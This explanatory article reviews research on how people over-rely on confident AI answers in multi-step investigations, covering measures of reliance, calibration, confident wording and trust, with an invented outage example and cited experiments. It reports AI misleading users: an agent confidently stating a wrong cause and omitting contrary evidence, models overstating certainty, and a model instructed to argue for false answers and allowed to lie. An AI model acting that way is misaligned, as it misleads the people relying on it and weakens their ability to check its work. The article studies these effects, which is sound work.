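# Human over-reliance on confident but unreliable AI answers in multi-step investigations

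## Over-reliance on AI answers and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, or giving the system a step it cannot do reliably. Engineers and psychologists studied the same failure in pilots and plant operators decades before chatbots existed. Over-reliance is a particular problem in multi-step investigations, such as the search for a diagnosis or the cause of a system failure, because each step builds on answers the investigator has already accepted.

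In an invented example, an online shop loses orders for three hours one afternoon. The engineer on duty asks an assistant (an AI system, based on a language model, that answers questions or carries out tasks) to find out why. The assistant works as an agent, which means it carries out many steps on its own. It searches the server logs, builds a timeline and writes a report, in which it concludes without any expression of doubt that a software update caused the loss. The true cause was an expired certificate, the digital file that the shop's servers use to prove their identity to the payment company. Orders resumed when a scheduled job renewed it. However, the timeline is accurate, and the update did go live a few minutes before the orders stopped. The engineer accepts the report, reverses the update and starts looking for the fault in the update's code.

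Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call this over-reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They treat it as an action, usually unintended, and distinguish it from dependence, the long-run habit of letting a system replace one's own judgment. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer. The engineer would under-rely by distrusting the accurate timeline and spending an hour rebuilding it by hand.

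The older terms automation bias and complacency overlap with these. Automation bias describes decisions in which someone follows a machine's advice, or fails to act because the machine gave no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. If the engineer blames the update even though the logs contain refused connections that point to the certificate, that is an error of commission. If the engineer never checks the available expiry date because the shop's monitoring software raised no alert, that is an error of omission. Complacency describes a lapse in attention, in which people reduce their monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Experimenters have seen it mostly in people doing several tasks at once.

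### Automation research and calibrated trust

Much of this thinking goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs then get harder. Skills fade without practice, leaving the operator less able to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happens. More seriously, Bainbridge called it an impossible task for the operator to judge whether the machine is working well, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

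The engineer faces a milder version of this problem. They don't have to check anything in real time and can still read the logs, but reading the logs is the work they wanted to avoid.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse". They called the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and attributed it largely to false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

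In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) then asked what drives misuse and disuse. Their cases include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Their answer centres on trust, an attitude they define as the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. They treat reliance as a behaviour, separate from trust. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an engineer who doubts an AI assistant may still use its answer because a manager is waiting, while another who trusts it completely may do the job by hand because asking would take longer.

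Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the assistant is right on that kind of question. Lee and See distinguish two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if the assistant is nearly always right about timelines and only half the time about causes, but the engineer trusts it almost equally on both. Specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. The shop engineer's trust lacks both, since a good timeline led the engineer to trust a bad diagnosis.

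Trust questionnaires are weak evidence of reliance because people's attitudes can differ from their behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected self-reports. They warn that people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

### Counting accepted errors

Suppose the engineer puts 100 questions to the assistant over several months, and someone later establishes which answers were right.

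| Assistant's answer | Accepted | Rejected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 | 80 | Under-reliance: 4/80 = 5% |
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 | Over-reliance: 14/20 = 70% |
| All | 90 | 10 | 100 | Acceptance: 90/100 = 90% |

The engineer accepted 90 of the assistant's 100 answers, only slightly more than the 80 that were right, but those 90 included 14 of the 20 wrong answers. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many errors got through, since someone who rejected ten answers at random would also accept 90, including 18 wrong ones on average.

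Overall accuracy is not much more informative. The engineer judged 82 of the 100 answers correctly, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. A person who accepted every answer without reading it would have judged 80 correctly. Still, accuracy is the measure studies report most often. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 studies they examined, over-reliance in 13 and under-reliance in 8.

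The choice of denominator also matters. The 70% measures how likely this user is to accept an answer when it is wrong. For a long investigation, the share of accepted answers that are wrong may be more useful, because later steps rely on the accepted answers. Here that share is 14 out of 90, or about 16%. It would fall if the assistant improved, even if the engineer got no better at catching errors.

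### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to reject

The engineer might miss 14 errors because the wrong answers look just like the right ones, or because they look slightly suspicious and the engineer rejects only answers that look very suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

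Treat a wrong answer as the signal. A hit is the rejection of a wrong answer, so the engineer's hit rate is 6/20 = 0.30. A false alarm is the rejection of a right one, at a rate of 4/80 = 0.05. The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more on average, and that the two bell curves of suspicion overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point at which suspicion becomes rejection, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas, in which z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

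d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.1

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (−0.52 − 1.64) ≈ 1.1

The values of d′ and c are both 1.1 by coincidence. A d′ of zero would mean that the engineer could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so 1.1 is a modest ability. A c of zero would mean no leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers, so 1.1 is a strong reluctance to reject them.

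A warier colleague might see the same 100 answers and reject 14 of the wrong ones and 23 of the right ones. This colleague's over-reliance is 30%, compared with the engineer's 70%, but d′ is still about 1.1. The colleague rejects more answers without being any better than the engineer at telling right ones from wrong ones. A more discerning colleague who also rejects 14 wrong answers, but only 4 right ones, has a d′ of about 2.2. Both colleagues have an over-reliance of 30%, so a study that reported only that measure would not show the difference between them.

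Wariness may still be worthwhile. The engineer misses 14 errors and needlessly rejects 4 answers, while the wary colleague misses 6 errors and needlessly rejects 23 answers. The wary colleague therefore does better if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is plausible for an error early in an investigation.

The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't separate how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they choose one answer. In an example from Wixted, two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while the second says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well. The second person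 scores lower because they say "old" more readily.

Tests of how well people check AI output can have the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that if a test counts only the errors caught, a person who rejects everything gets full marks. The paper recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring both. If a session contains three errors and the user misses all of them, the hit rate is zero and the scoring formula fails. The correction described in the paper adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which makes the hit rate 0.5/4 = 0.125. The estimate is still rough with so few errors, so the paper advises pooling several tasks.

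In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others got a recommendation, prepared with the language model GPT-4 and right 70% of the time, with or without further help. One group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw only a recommendation said "present" on less evidence than people working alone (a drop of 0.19 in c), and adding an explanation made the drop larger (0.34). The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the unaided threshold but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

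The signal in that experiment was the theme, not a mistake by the AI, so the results do not measure how many AI errors people miss. The paper's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as novices also seems a stretch, because the participants were lay people who differed in their knowledge of the puzzles. The warning that advice can change how much evidence a person demands without changing their accuracy does apply to longer work.

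### Answering before and after the advice

Agreeing with the assistant is also no sign of reliance on it if the engineer already suspected the update before asking. To measure an assistant's influence, most experimenters use the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people take advice from each other. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and predicted again.

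Suppose the 100 questions in the table had all been yes-or-no questions, and the engineer had written down an answer before seeing the assistant's. The results might split like this:

| First answer | Assistant's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 8 |

Only the 42 cases in the top two rows, where engineer and assistant initially disagreed, clearly show reliance. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to such cases. The engineer switched to the assistant's answer in 32 of them, a switch fraction of 76%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues devised, both of which would ideally be 100%. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong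 switch to correct advice, which here is 26 of 30 cases, or 87%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice, which here is 6 of 12 cases, or 50%.

In the eight cases in the bottom row, the engineer accepted a wrong AI answer that matched their own wrong first guess. The simple table counts these cases as over-reliance, but the paired ratios leave them out. They still matter in an investigation, because the engineer may stop searching when an AI answer supports a mistaken hunch.

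Different measures share the name "over-reliance." The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. For the engineer, that gives 6 out of 42, or 14%, whereas the simple table gave 70%. Readers can compare two published over-reliance rates only after checking the denominators.

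People can rely partly on AI advice when the answer is a number, and researchers measure how much they do with the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes this as how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between the two. An engineer who guesses 200 lost orders, hears 400 from the assistant and settles on 350 has moved 150 of a possible 200, a weight of 0.75. In that study's forecasting task, a related estimate put the weight on a company's AI at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.79. When a personal AI also gave advice, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) similarly reports that most people choosing pension portfolios moved in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their initial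 judgment, and often made further changes that the AI had not proposed.

This design may well understate over-reliance in ordinary use, because it makes people give an answer before they see the advice. The shop engineer asked because they had no answer of their own. Requiring an initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that researchers test as a remedy for over-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used this design, and 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers. Few looked at how reliance develops over time.

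### Free text, partly right answers and open tasks

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that all of these measures are difficult to apply to language models. Earlier studies mostly used systems that output a label, such as "approve" or "reject". A conversation has no single moment of acceptance, because the user asks, refines and asks again, and an early suggestion can shape later questions even if the user never explicitly accepts it. An answer in prose can also be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The report on the lost orders contains an accurate timeline, a true statement about the update and a false claim about the cause, so marking the whole report "accepted" or "rejected" would not show whether the user believed the false claim. The same assistant also writes code, looks up facts and gives career advice, and these tasks have different standards for a right answer, or no definite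 standard at all.

They propose finer measures, such as scoring acceptance claim by claim, comparing the user's draft with the final text, tracking how much the user adopts from turn to turn, or recording whether the user opens the cited sources. Such records would also help distinguish users who check an answer from those who don't. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) objects that outcome-based measures cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. An engineer who tests a correct explanation before accepting it gets the same score as one who accepts it unchecked. The difference shows only when an answer is wrong, which is why so many experimenters plant errors.

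Figures from outside the laboratory are rougher. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. They counted a report only if all three models labeled it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reports over the decade. The database cannot be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, because it does not count the wrong answers that users caught or those that nobody noticed.

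Their most debatable proposal is to judge reliance by outcomes, so that a user over-relies if they follow the assistant and fail to reach their goal. This makes sense for open-ended tasks without an answer key. In the invented case, though, it would miss the over-reliance, at least at first. The engineer followed the assistant and reversed the update, and orders were flowing because the certificate had already been renewed. Ibrahim and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers to measure some outcomes days or weeks later, but the shop's mistake might not surface until the certificate next expires.

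## How confident wording affects acceptance

In the invented outage, the report gave the wrong cause in the same flat tone as the correct times in the timeline, and the engineer had little besides the wording to judge it by. The language model behind an assistant computes a probability for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. These probabilities give some indication of whether an answer is right, but chat products rarely display them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users rely on the text instead. They may see a stated confidence ("I am 80% sure"), a hedge or a refusal to answer.

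People also infer confidence from features of an answer that were not meant to express it. In an experiment described in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants judged people and AI systems to be more confident when the answers came quickly. A fluent tone, a long explanation, precise detail and several citations can all make an answer look more reliable.

None of these signals necessarily tracks accuracy. Stated numbers look the most exact but may be the least reliable. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of scenarios that called for uncertainty when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the four figures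 should have added up to 100%. They added up to roughly 135% to 243% when the options were presented as the user's answers, and to 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. This is a reason to discount an assistant's reply when a user asks how sure it is of something it has just written.

Training partly explains the confident wording. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, name this kind of scoring as a root cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that later training, in which models learn to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people, makes their confidence less reliable even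 when it makes them more accurate. They checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no measure of how reliable the models' confidence is.

Links can raise people's trust in a chatbot's answer even when they played no part in producing it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer. Some answers carried one or five links, which were either valid or random. The researchers' software found the valid links by searching after the model had written its answer, and took the random ones from other people's questions. Both kinds raised trust, though valid links raised it more, and five links had no more effect than one. When people checked where a random link led, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without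 links.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Suppose three assistants answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 answers | 70 | 30 |
| B | 70% on all 100 answers | 70 | 30 |
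| C | 90% on 50 answers | 45 | 5 |
| C | 50% on the other 50 | 25 | 25 |

Assistant A is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A user who believes its stated 90% confidence expects 10 errors in 100 answers and gets 30. The usual measure of this gap is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Assistant A's answers form a single group, so its calibration error is 0.20, while B and C both have a calibration error of zero.

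However, B's confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. A user with time to check 50 answers from A or B would encounter 15 of the 30 errors on average. A user who checked C's 50 less confident answers would encounter 25. This second property is called discrimination, and researchers often measure it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and B score 0.5, the same as chance, and C scores 0.74.

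### What models know and what readers think they know

A model can have useful internal probabilities and still write text that doesn't convey them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal probabilities with readers' estimates. Participants each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. Their internal probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, about the same as assistant C's, while the readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions.

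In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or close variants, regardless of the models' internal probability. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the single-sentence answers had about nine. An agent's report on an outage would be many times longer than any of these, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect keeps growing with length.

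Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in those cases, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, apparently because they knew too little to find better ones. Across the exam experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A hedge could be more useful in an investigation. If the report had called the update only a possible cause, the engineer could have gone back to the logs to look for another.

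Earlier work suggested that hedges change people's behaviour as well as their beliefs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite two 2024 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, as finding that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant.

### When confidence is high, low or misplaced

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of that pattern. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was really a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly, which was still better than the roughly 26% that people in a pilot study solved unaided.

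On eight of the 20 puzzles, the script gave right advice with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. On seven, it gave wrong advice with high confidence or right advice with low confidence, and on the other five its confidence was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the final one on the first eight puzzles, and by 2 points on the seven, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

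Fregosi and colleagues measured two mistakes: giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. They report each as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
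| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made wrong advice more persuasive, with a ratio more than three times that for low confidence. Even so, people who started with the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up. Low confidence in right advice did more harm than high confidence in wrong advice. Most people who started out wrong switched when right advice came with high confidence, but most kept their wrong answer when the advice came with low confidence. An assistant that hedged everything would therefore reduce over-reliance but cause a good deal of under-reliance.

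The paper also gives ratios for "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" advice, but these add little information. Wrong advice given with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition, so the two comparisons use almost the same answers.

Each puzzle had the same confidence label for every participant, so the effects of confidence are mixed up with differences between the puzzles. Those differences might explain why wrong advice did less damage with medium confidence than with low. The first column leaves out people who switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, and there may have been many of them on puzzles this hard. An engineer who has seen an assistant get most things right may also react differently from someone advised by a script that is wrong half the time.

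Users may find it hard to learn to ignore misplaced confidence, because they often fail to notice it. Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence was appropriate (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch. Such a small difference is weak evidence for this, especially as the ratings depended much more on whether confidence was high (2.48) or low (1.87). *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which only 26% of those who worked with an overconfident AI recognised, when asked directly, that it was overconfident. The rate of over-reliance was 41% in this group, against 28% in the group whose AI was calibrated.

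An assistant's certainty can also affect how sure users are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Explanations of the AI's answer or of its uncertainty made no difference. Having access to AI advice may also discourage doubt. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, only 3% of people with AI advice admitted they didn't know, against 44% of those without.

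### Conversational tone

An answer can persuade without any statement of confidence. In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they presented as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing misinformation. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

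Participants found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that when the assistant chatted like a person, people were less likely to assume it was mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that a warm tone increased agreement with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

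Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more skeptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while the rest could choose whether to click it. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so.

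Those who chose to click may already have had doubts. More importantly, every answer in the experiment was false, so the result could reflect either better detection of false answers or greater wariness of all answers. Participants also rated credibility after a single exchange, whereas an engineer may spend an afternoon with an assistant and act on its answers.

### How often current assistants are wrong

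The best assistants make far fewer mistakes than they did a year ago. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on v1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

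Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. It gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9% or so. So when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium reasoning setting. That difference may matter as much as accuracy to a user who has to decide which answers to accept.

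Errors also persist on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The top five averaged 86% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%.

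These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, the models had no tools, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Still, seeing an assistant solve one problem is weaker evidence than it seems that it will solve a similar one. Asking again helps only sometimes, since on average about half of a model's shortfall from a perfect score came from questions it got wrong on all six tries.

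Kelly and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for hedging in the wrong answers. It found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failures it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. Anthropic's models may therefore give more warning of errors, but the researchers did not label hedging in the right answers. If a model hedges just as often when it is right, its hedges don't help users find errors.

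For the same reason, making fewer errors does not by itself make an assistant's confidence informative. Suppose an assistant gets 97 of 100 answers right and sounds equally sure of them all. If it stated 97% confidence in each answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but like assistant B it would not show which three were wrong. A user who checked ten answers at random would find 0.3 errors on average. If the assistant instead hedged on ten answers, including two of the wrong ones, checking those ten would turn up two errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Obvious fabrications are easy to catch, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes, and the trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing.

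An agent's misplaced confidence can do harm before the user reads its answer. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent must repeatedly judge whether it has enough evidence to act or should gather more. In the outage, an overconfident agent could conclude that the update was the cause and never open the logs that recorded the refused connections. Its report would then omit the evidence that might have made the engineer doubt that conclusion.

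## How trust changes over a series of answers

The shop engineer judges an answer by its wording and by months of experience with the assistant. They trust it partly because its earlier answers seemed right. How justified that trust is depends on how the engineer decided that those answers were right.

We can treat this kind of trust as an estimate of how often the assistant is right. Statisticians often write such an estimate as a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a is the number of right answers behind the estimate and b is the number of wrong ones. The mean, a/(a + b), is the engineer's estimate of the chance that the next answer is right. Each new answer adds one to a if it is right, or to b if it is wrong.

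Suppose the engineer starts from Beta(8, 2), as if they had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. The assistant then gives five wrong answers in a row.

| What the engineer learns about the five answers | New belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five were wrong | Beta(8, 7) | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Nothing | Beta(8, 2) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Nothing, but they count every unchallenged answer as right | Beta(13, 2) | 13/15 = 0.87 |

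The same five errors can therefore lower the engineer's trust, leave it unchanged or raise it. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because, after the outage, the engineer reversed the update, saw orders flowing and had good reason to count another success.

The arithmetic also treats all questions alike. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. The engineer would need separate counts for questions about timelines and causes, and each count would grow more slowly.

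### Five conversations, with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people's trust in an assistant depends on how accurate it has been. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth the same size. In the first two experiments, participants got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie.

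The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Feedback made a difference, but most participants still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They had little else to rely on, because the researchers had chosen a question each person felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about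 40% would have switched by chance. Across all three groups, average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The three switch rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's record made no detectable difference.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the groups had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct. The table gives the share of participants who abandoned their right answer.

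| Assistant's record and format | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, hint only | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, hint only | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the one with the bad record slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

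The 67% measures over-reliance because the fifth answer was always false. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the assistant proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of and accepted its false one. Only 38% did so when nobody had confirmed the assistant's earlier answers. Feedback brought people's trust into line with the assistant's record, but a good record also made the next error more convincing. An engineer who verifies an assistant's first four answers and finds them correct may be especially likely to accept a mistake in the fifth.

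The finding that people learn nothing without feedback is partly due to the experiment's design. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. The always-right assistant agreed when the participant was right, and the always-wrong assistant agreed when the participant was wrong. Because participants felt sure of all four answers, the two assistants looked much the same to them apart from the quality of their arguments. In effect, the experiment tested whether people can judge an assistant's reliability from its arguments alone.

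An engineer who knows the shop's servers well can also judge the assistant by how it does on matters they already understand. Jones and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which people learned how good an advisor was without being told. Some bad advice is easy to recognise, such as a guess that the US constitution dates from 1450.

When the assistant disagreed with participants in the first four conversations of the second experiment, 83% gave way to the always-right assistant and 53% to the always-wrong one. Participants also later rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often. Yet they were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If investigators behave the same way, an engineer could reject one bad answer and still trust the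 assistant just as much on the next question.

### Hints, arguments and human advisors

In the third experiment, conversation changed 42% of answers overall, compared with 17% for bare hints. A record of accurate answers made both formats more persuasive by a similar amount, at least on the study's main measure. This suggests that participants relied on the assistant because its earlier answers had been accurate, and that rapport added little.

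Discussion exposed false claims mainly to people who were already confident and right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which people couldn't tell from the AI's record whether its current claim was true. They estimate that for someone 50% confident in their first answer, a true claim was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. Among the hints, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones.

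This protection is limited because people tend to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, as 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were.

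Research on conspiracy theories, a very different subject, has produced similar results. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models arguing against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than models arguing for them. Participants misled by a model came to trust AI more, although later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs.

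In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors recruited from among the participants. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. They ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

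People trusted the AI before it had a track record. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% deferred to it, compared with 50% who deferred to human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and mostly lose it rather than build it up.

The human advisors were amateurs, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer, so the comparison favours the AI. But AI seems to keep its advantage against experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it was limited to human speed and message length. Much of the AI's advantage appears to come from the amount of information it provides, and GPT-5's messages in the fourth experiment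 were about four times as long as the human ones.

### Asking the assistant to defend its answer

A user who has doubts but no outside feedback may ask the assistant about them. The shop engineer might object that the update never touched the payment code and ask why the report blames the update.

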